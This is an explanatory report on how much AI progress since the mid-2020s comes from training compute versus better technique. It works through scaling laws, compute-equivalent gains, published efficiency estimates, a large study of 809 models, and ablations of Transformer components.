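# Technique versus scale in AI progress since the mid-2020s, and whether technique has reached diminishing returns

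## What counts as scale, what counts as technique, and how a gain is measured

An AI system can improve because its developers use more computing power to train it (scale) or because they get more out of the computing power they use (technique). Both have grown together for more than a decade, often in the same models, so the record of progress doesn't directly show how much each contributed. Some people think the large ideas have already been found and only small tweaks to technique remain, in which case further progress would depend on bigger data centres. Others think developers are still finding ways to do much more with the same hardware.

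Sutton (2019) gave the best-known account of the contrast between cleverness and computing power in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit ever-cheaper computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. But he was criticizing hand-built knowledge, and a general method that uses computation well is itself a technique, so the essay does not settle how much of today's progress comes from technique and how much from computing power.

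Technique, in the broad sense, is everything that changes what a model can do for a given amount of training compute: the architecture (the design of the network), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts it during training), the training procedure and the data. Data counts because cleaner or better-chosen text can teach a model more with the same compute. Published definitions vary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, uses "software progress" for algorithms and data together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses "algorithmic progress" for the first stage of training only, and its method cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

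### Training compute and the two stages of training

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six are used to produce a prediction and four to calculate how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less.

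Under the same rule, adding parameters or tokens counts as scale because it requires more operations. Finding a better way to divide a fixed number of operations between parameters and tokens counts as technique.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, which is chiefly reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and its developers' software strengthens whatever led to good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes post-training as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Training compute covers both stages but excludes the compute a model uses when people run it, which some techniques rely on heavily. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that asking a model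 to reason step by step, which needs no extra training, makes each answer take about ten times as much compute. If scale is measured by training compute alone, the whole benefit of step-by-step reasoning is counted as technique.

### Loss and the scaling law

The standard measure of pretraining is loss, where lower is better. If a model is given "The capital of France is" and assigns the next word, "Paris", a probability of 0.5, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average per token over a large body of text it was not trained on.

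Loss falls with compute along a curve regular enough to have a formula, the scaling law. In its simple form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, sets out with slightly different letters, it reads

L = E + k·C^(−a)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and k and a are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of actual training runs. E is the irreducible loss, a floor that no amount of compute would remove. The rest, k·C^(−a), is the reducible loss, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks.

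The exponent is small. With a = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, and so removes about 11% of it. The next factor of ten removes 11% of what is left. Starting from a reducible loss of 1:

| Training compute | Reducible loss left | Removed by this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | |
| 10× | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100× | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000× | 0.708 | 0.086 |

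Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by slightly less than the one before. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute.

The figure of 0.05 is less precise than the table suggests. Kaplan and colleagues obtained it in 2020 from a formula with no floor, which treats the whole loss as reducible. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys later work, reports about 0.05 from nearly every study that leaves the floor out. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), this omission can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. If the exponent were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about 21% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss would take about a thousand times the compute, instead of the million times needed at 0.05. The size of the diminishing returns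 is therefore quite uncertain, but any small positive exponent produces them.

The scaling law has forecast well. Kaplan and colleagues found that it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The law is an empirical fit rather than a theorem, and its slope differs between training set-ups. Its constants apply only to a particular architecture, optimizer and dataset, and technique changes them.

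### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

To compare a new technique with more compute, researchers need both in one unit. Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
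3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to match that second result.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

A technique's gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given result. If a model without the technique needs five times as much compute to perform as well as a model with it, the gain is 5.

The scaling law converts an improvement in loss into a gain of this kind, and a large gain can correspond to a small change in the model's predictions. Suppose a technique cuts the reducible loss by 5%. With a = 0.05, a developer would need about 2.8 times the compute to get the same cut by scale alone. With a = 0.1, it would be about 1.7 times. The weaker the returns to compute, the more compute it takes to match a given improvement in technique.

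The gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues found that InstructGPT, an early method of training a model on human examples and preferences, improved instruction-following as much as increasing training compute more than 3,900 times, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. They advise treating the number as a rough guide to a technique's significance, since extra compute tends to help on all kinds of tasks and many techniques do not. The gain can vary with model size too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute because some changes help more in larger training runs.

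Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the techniques in use. It measures how much compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old techniques. For example, if training compute grows 4 times in a year and new techniques provide a compute-equivalent gain of 3 times, effective compute grows 12 times. The growth in training compute in this example is close to the 4.1 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models.

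Credit for the 12-fold growth can't be split by looking at each factor alone. From a starting value of 1, compute alone would have added 3 and technique alone would have added 2, but together they added 11. The remaining 6 comes from the two acting together. Logarithms solve this by turning multiplication into addition. Growth of 4 times is 2 doublings, growth of 3 times is about 1.58, and growth of 12 times is about 3.58. Compute supplied 2 of the 3.58 doublings, or about 56%, and technique supplied the other 44%.

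Ho and colleagues did the same calculation for pretraining between 2014 and 2023. They estimated that physical compute grew about a million times and that technique added a gain of about 22,000 times, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times. Compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of that growth. Such shares divide up the growth that occurred, but they do not show what would have happened if either factor had stayed fixed. If a technique helps only in large training runs, a developer who held compute fixed would also have lost part of the gain from technique.

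### Three claims that go by "diminishing returns"

People who say AI has reached diminishing returns may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

"Diminishing returns" may mean that each additional unit of compute brings less improvement. This has been true for as long as scaling laws have existed, including in the years of fastest progress, because it follows from their small exponent. Developers offset it by multiplying compute by a constant factor each year instead of adding a constant amount.

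A different claim is that the field found its big improvements early and each new technique now brings less than the last. On this view, new techniques multiply efficiency by 1.2, while earlier ones multiplied it by 2 or 10. Experiments that add or remove one technique at a time can test this. Even if the claim is true, progress from technique is not necessarily slowing. A laboratory that finds six techniques worth 1.2 times each in a year still roughly triples its efficiency, provided their effects multiply in full.

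Finding six may take many more people and experiments than finding one, however. Epoch AI measures returns to research effort with a number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples, and if r is 0.5, it grows by a factor of only about 1.4. A field with a constant number of researchers needs ten years to double the research it accumulated in its first ten, and another twenty to double it again, so at r = 1 each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the last. Efficiency can still rise at a steady rate if the number of researchers, or of machines doing research, rises too, so a steady trend in efficiency is compatible with steeply rising research effort.

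### Loss and capability are different yardsticks

All of these quantities depend on a measure of performance, and the choice of measure changes the answers. Loss is the obvious candidate because it is smooth and easy to compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many methods in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that we should therefore track progress in prediction.

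But loss describes the model as it stands after pretraining, so it does not reflect later reinforcement learning, as Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, pointed out in reply. OpenAI also says that step-by-step reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). More basically, loss depends on the probability a model gives to each token, whereas success at most tasks depends on whether its answer is right. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows analytically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. A new model that is more accurate but also more confident can still have higher perplexity if its accuracy has not risen enough to match its confidence. The analysis does not establish how often this happens in practice.

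The alternative is to measure what models can do. A single benchmark works poorly over long periods because it no longer separates models once they score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to avoid this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which Epoch AI traces to educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The method puts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so an old model and a new one can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

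The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In September 2026 the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. As with IQ, ten points near the top may not be the same increase in ability as ten points lower down. A model that its developers have tuned to the benchmarks will also score higher than its ability warrants.

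How far the two yardsticks can part is visible in figures that Anthropic published in December 2026, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces. They set pretraining loss beside Anthropic's own version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

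All four are OpenAI models. The first three have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. That gap is larger than the one between Epoch AI's two reference models, though the scales are not strictly comparable. *Epoch AI*, an entry in an online reference guide, explains that Anthropic's version relies largely on the company's own internal benchmarks. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the other three but scores below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained further to reason.

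The trends in loss and the ECI diverged in the same way during 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast from April 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that loss at OpenAI fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026.

A method that works entirely in post-training therefore has no compute-equivalent gain when measured by loss, but possibly a very large one when measured by capability. Many published estimates are based on loss, so they leave out much of what developers have worked on since 2024. The remaining questions are how much of recent progress is due to compute and how much to technique, whether the gains from technique have flattened, and how much room is left for improvement on a fixed amount of compute.

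## How fast efficiency has improved and how much of the credit belongs to compute

Most estimates of how fast technique improves come from records of released models. Each record must include a release date, a measure of performance and a figure for training compute, which researchers often have to estimate because developers keep it secret. Researchers have turned these records into a yearly rate in two ways.

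One method is to fix a level of performance and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Suppose the first model to score 40 on some test took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a year later another developer reached 40 with 10²⁴. At that level, technique improved tenfold in a year. The researcher plots the training compute of each record-setting model against its release date and fits a line. This requires no theory of how performance depends on compute, but there are rarely more than a handful of points, and theLevel chosen affects the answer. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that this choice could change the result by about a factor of ten. Early models would have needed only a little more compute to reach an easy threshold, so technique looks unimportant. They might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard one, in which case technique seems to explain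 almost everything.

The other way is to fit a regression to all the models at once, giving a formula that predicts performance from compute and release date. Suppose it shows that ten times the compute adds 10 points when the date is held fixed, and that a year adds 5 points when compute is held fixed. A year of technique then has the same effect as multiplying compute by √10, or about 3.2, since doing that twice gives a factor of ten and adds 10 points. If ten times the compute added only 5 points, the same year would be equivalent to a full factor of ten. A smaller estimate of compute's effect therefore makes technique appear to improve faster, and a modest error in that estimate becomes a large error in the yearly rate.

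Some ambiguity would remain even with better data. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) compares two quantities: the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results, and the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 results. The two are equal only if the gain from technique is the same at every scale.

### The published estimates

Later work usually starts from the 2024 study of pretraining by Ho and colleagues. They collected the losses of 231 models on standard collections of text and began with a scaling law that separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

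L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

They then assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N and D by constant factors. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they chose one in which the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which most people round to 3. The conference version of the paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which corresponds to gains of 64 to 1.5 times a year.

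In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues extrapolated the gain of 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023 from a slightly faster rate, which they pooled from the ten best versions of the formula. No newer model in their data matches an older one with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. In later experiments, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attributed most of a gain of this size to a few changes that help more in larger training runs. Ho and colleagues also found no slowdown in technique when they compared rates of progress before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, markedly so for 2017 but usually only slightly for the other years, though they had too little data to rule out small changes in pace.

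*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) repeated the exercise with benchmark scores instead of loss, which captures some of the effect of post-training. The researchers first measured how capability rises with compute when technique stays the same. They used 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained the models within each generation by a single recipe. On their scale, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, improved by about 0.30 units a year beyond what their extra compute would predict. A year of progress in technique therefore raised capability about as much as using roughly 6 times the compute (10^(0.30/0.39)).

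That figure depends heavily on the 12 Llama models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives an estimate of 4-fold a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. They also had to assume that technique gives the same gain at every scale, because they had too few models to test this.

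The highest rates come from fitting trend lines to the models that needed the least training compute to reach each capability level. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median across capability levels was 16 times a year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data was 57. But the individual lines ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000, and none included more than eight models. A commenter suspected that two models with unusually large training runs, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When Scher excluded them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

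Anson Ho, who worked on both earlier studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His list also includes *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which puts the efficiency gain at threefold a year. Ho's own best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day. Developers publish so little about post-training compute that nobody has been able to measure a trend for that stage.

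| Source | What it tracks | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | Compute for a given benchmark capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2–40× |
| Scher | Cheapest model to match an existing score, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

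In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* found that estimates of efficiency progress still differed by an order of magnitude.

Prices offer a partial check, because a more efficient model usually costs less to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. When they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, where competition leaves little room for a markup, and divided out the falling price of hardware, the decline was about 3 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this agrees closely with the 2024 estimate and with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one figure measures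 the compute needed to train a model and another measures the cost of running one, and a developer can lower either without lowering the other.

### Two models with equal training compute

Comparing two models avoids some of these difficulties. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took the same amount of compute to train. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. That improvement has to come from technique, since training compute didn't increase.

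The two models used that compute very differently. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token, while gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter used, so equal compute would let the newer model train on about 49 times as much text.

Ho used the relationship between MMLU scores and pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute an older kind of model would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The result implies that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, which compounds to between 32 and about 3,100 over five years.

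This estimate has errors in both directions. OpenAI's techniques improved from one of those non-reasoning models to the next, so some of the improvement along the curve came from technique rather than compute, which makes the gain look too small. Counting only training compute has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the extra compute gpt-oss-20b uses to reason step by step before it answers. The model may also have learned from the outputs of a larger model, whose training the comparison ignores.

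Comparisons within a single developer's models give similar numbers. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* compares successive Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, at roughly equal compute and finds gains of about 1 to 10 times a year. One pair shows a gain of nearly 4 times in seven months, while two others show little improvement over three months. Scher points to a larger jump between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly 40 times a year. However, the newer model reasoned step by step and wrote so many more tokens that it cost more to run.

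### Whether better technique goes with bigger budgets

The regression in the 2024 study treats technique as a function of the date alone, which ignores differences in skill between developers in the same year. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three families of models, each trained by its developer with a fixed recipe. The compute they need to reach the same score on a test of common sense differs by a factor of ten or more.

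*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how the regression's yearly rate for technique can come out too low or too high. If the developers with the best techniques also train the largest models, the regression attributes all of those models' success to their size. It then overstates the value of compute, and the yearly rate for technique comes out too low. The rate comes out too high if a developer with better techniques can lead the market on a modest budget and sees no reason to spend more, because good technique then goes with small training runs and the regression understates the value of compute.

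Whitfill considers both scenarios plausible. The effect can be large either way. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the regression estimate was 16.5% when good technique went with large datasets and 93% when it went with small ones.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of training text while holding technique fixed give an exponent β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. The logarithmic growth rate is the effect of a year divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make that rate nine times too large. After correction, a yearly improvement of 3 times would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13 times. Technique would then have improved by 13% a year instead of 200%, and nine years of progress would amount to a factor of 3 instead of roughly 20,000.

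Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and there are reasons to doubt the full correction. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the size of the models in their data. The two exponents also come from different formulas: the experimental one includes an irreducible loss, which Ho and colleagues mostly left out because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. Leaving it out lowers the exponent, but it also lowers the measured effect of a year by about the same proportion, so the ratio between them need not change much. When Ho and colleagues included the irreducible loss as a check, their halving time stayed about the same.

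The objection weakens the estimates for recent years much less. *A Rosetta Stone* takes its compute slope from models that share a recipe, so differences in technique between developers can't distort it. A comparison at equal compute doesn't have to separate the effects of technique and compute. If technique improved by only 13% a year, gpt-oss-20b would be about 1.8 times as efficient as GPT-3, but the low end of Ho's estimate is 32 times. A gain of several times a year since 2020 therefore looks sound, though the exact rate is uncertain. Most of the evidence for earlier years comes from the 2024 study, and its rate could be much too high or too low. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set how much compute each technique gets.

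### Why catching up is faster than advancing the frontier

Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year is higher than the 3 to 10 times of other studies partly because the studies measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing level of capability falls. Progress at the frontier, meaning the improvement in the best models that comes from better technique, is harder to measure because it depends on how far old techniques would have gone with far more compute than anyone gave them.

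A developer that is catching up has the advantage of knowing that the result is possible, and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. It can also train on the leading model's outputs, a method called distillation. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a small model reach existing capabilities cheaply but doesn't help a developer with the largest training run surpass those capabilities.

The first model to reach a level is also often an inefficient one, because its developer was trying to get there first, not to use as little compute as possible. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to pass 45 on the index. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored at a similar level with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Epoch AI describes a similar case, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about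 a month later with a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would grow by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

Errors in the data also inflate the measured rates. Each line runs through the models with the lowest compute figures, and some of those figures are low because they are wrong. Scher got rates of around 200 times a year before correcting a few such entries. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks in the index. *Rosetta Stone* uses the same kind of lines on its own capability scale and reports a median of about 10 times a year, with individual lines ranging from 2 to 400. Catch-up rates matter for how soon a capability becomes cheap enough for many developers to reproduce, but they probably overstate how much technique adds to the best models.

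### Dividing the credit

Compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in prediction using Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over every possible order of introducing the factors. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5 to 40% to technique.

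Technique's share was smaller in the later comparisons. Scale accounts for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 language model to a 2016 one, but about 93% of the improvement from a 2018 model to GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in technique over the same years, so they think its share more likely fell because spending on compute sped up than because technique was running out.

*A Rosetta Stone* implies a larger role for technique. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and the researchers calculate that around 0.3 units of that, a little over half, would have come with no growth in training compute. Their range for the 0.3 figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

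The largest study of the question gives most of the credit at the frontier to compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and converted it to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They then used a regression to explain the scores by four things:

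- the model's training compute
- its release period, as a measure of technique that all developers share
- its developer, as a measure of proprietary technique, the "secret sauce" of the title
- whatever was left over, which they treat as specific to the model

The regression uses fixed effects, which give each period and each developer its own constant to absorb whatever its models have in common. The study treats minor developers as three groups. The regression can then compare models that differ in compute but come from the same period and developer. In that comparison, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%.

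Shared technique improved by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the improvement was roughly 3.5 times a year, in line with the lower estimates above. Developers differed by more than that factor of 7.5. Compared with small developers, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one developer, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom.

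Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18% of the differences in performance to the developer and 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The first range is a share of the variation in scores across all 809 models, of which compute explains 32% and 47% is specific to individual models. The second comes from compute's share for two models, Llama 2 70B (77%) and GPT-4.5 (88%), each the best of its period. The study's coefficients reproduce both shares if gains are measured from a model trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of Llama 2 70B's training compute. The shares therefore describe each model's entire gain over that very small model, not the change between 2023 and 2025.

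The study reports that change separately, along with the change between two small models that reached about the same modest score at different dates:

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared technique | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
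| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model. Away from the frontier, technique accounts for all of it. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, with shared and proprietary technique contributing about equally. If small developers are included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

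### How far the 809-model study settles the matter

The frontier result depends on a few uncertain compute figures. OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4.5 took, so the study uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times Llama 2 70B's compute. A commenter on Scher's post puts GPT-4.5 at around 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of that. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 1.9 to the change in log-odds instead of 2.9.

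Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates and again found that compute dominated. In that version, the best recent model is DeepSeek V3, which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP. Scher cites an Epoch AI figure of 3.8 × 10²⁴ for a later version of the same model, about 17 times lower. The figures probably differ because the study multiplies training tokens by all of a model's parameters, whereas DeepSeek V3, like gpt-oss-20b, uses only a small part of its parameters on each token. The study's method therefore counts a saving from technique as extra compute. DeepSeek V3's score is about 1.8 higher than Llama 2 70B's in log-odds. The study credits compute with 1.5 of that, but with Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would account for only about 0.5.

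The slope is uncertain too. Among large models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute contributes about 1.7 of the 2.5 difference in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, or two-thirds. With this lower slope, the estimated improvement in shared technique is equivalent to about 50 times more compute instead of 7.5. These estimates come from only 61 models, but those are the models most similar to the frontier.

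A more basic problem is that the study mostly compares models with one another, and what explains the differences between models may not explain progress over time. If every developer adopted the same excellent new method on the same day, models would improve greatly, but the method would explain none of the differences between models released afterward. Compute, by contrast, differed by a factor of 1,321 between models near the top and bottom of the sample's range, so it was bound to explain a lot of the variation if it mattered at all.

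Only the period terms measure change over time directly, and there are just three periods. Shared technique improved between the first and second periods but not between the second and third. Technique may have flattened during 2024, but the study leaves out reasoning models such as o1, which used much of the new technique of late 2024. Most of the sample also consists of variants of about 200 base models, so it contains fewer independent training runs than its size suggests.

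Whitfill's objection applies here too. The developer terms control for lasting differences between companies, which is an improvement on the 2024 regression, but not for changes within a company. If a developer saves its best new ideas for its largest training run, the regression attributes the gains from those ideas to compute.

These accounts credit technique with some gains that came from using more compute to produce answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. When they held that cost fixed, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, improved about half as fast. Holding cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering.

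Compute and technique may not be separate causes of progress. Developers need compute to test new ideas, so having more of it can produce better technique as well as larger models. Whitfill and colleagues include this effect in a model of how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. Both that length and training compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this implies that progress is proportional to growth in compute, however much of that progress comes through better technique. OpenAI projects that growth in its compute will slow. Under that projection, the model predicts that systems able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability will arrive seven years later than the past trend suggests. Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental evidence for the link between compute and technique as limited.

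## What single changes to architecture and optimizer are worth

Trend lines show how fast technique has improved overall, but not which ideas were responsible. To identify those, researchers use ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component of a model to measure what it contributes. Ablations also test fairly directly the claim that only small tweaks remain.

### Reverting one component at a time

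Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. In each, they replaced one component with an older version, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and measured how much compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. The newer component's compute-equivalent gain is that amount divided by the compute the unaltered model needed.

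| What the component does | Newer version | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescales numbers inside the network to keep training stable | Before each layer | After each layer | 1.87× |
| Sets how parameters change at each step (the optimizer) | AdamW | SGD | 1.67× |
| Marks the order of the tokens | Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Supplies the nonlinear step in each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17× |
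| Provides the formula for the rescaling | RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Lowers the learning rate during the run | Cosine schedule | Other schedules | under 1.05× |

None of these gains reaches 2 times. But the architectural changes in the table all came in the years after the first Transformer of 2017, when AI was improving quickly. Single changes worth less than 2 times were already normal then, so finding more of them today doesn't show that progress in technique has slowed.

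The gains also can't be multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four things at once (the nonlinear step, the rescaling, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule) and measured a combined gain of 1.33, whereas the individual gains multiply to 3.55. When they also replaced the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, they measured a gain of 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7. Nearly all of that discrepancy comes from the four later changes, because the step from LSTM to Transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both totals.

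The likely reason is that the parts of a modern model depend on one another. If two techniques double efficiency together but do nothing alone, removing either one loses the whole factor of 2, so an ablation credits each with a gain of 2. Multiplying those gains gives 4, but the pair is worth only 2. Gundlach and colleagues suspect something similar here, with an old component doing worse inside a modern network than it did among other old components. Ablations can also understate gains. If two techniques fix the same problem, removing either one does little harm because the other still works.

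The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers got 1.33 from scaling curves fitted across many model sizes. When they compared individual training runs instead, the four changes together gave 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. On a logarithmic scale, the changes kept 23% of their predicted gain by the first method and 78% by the second.

Figures for single components vary too. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier tests of rotary encoding that found gains of 1.1 to 1.3, and another estimate of 1.7. They expect the gain to depend on the length of the training passages. AdamW's advantage depends on how carefully researchers tune its rival. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto nearly closed the gap by tuning it well, though Gundlach and colleagues still found a gain of 1.67 when they followed that advice. Some components also have benefits not included in this measure. For example, RMSNorm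 makes training more stable.

### Adding components at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, worked in the opposite direction, adding components to a basic version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps it and the basic model needed to reach the same loss.

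| Component added | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

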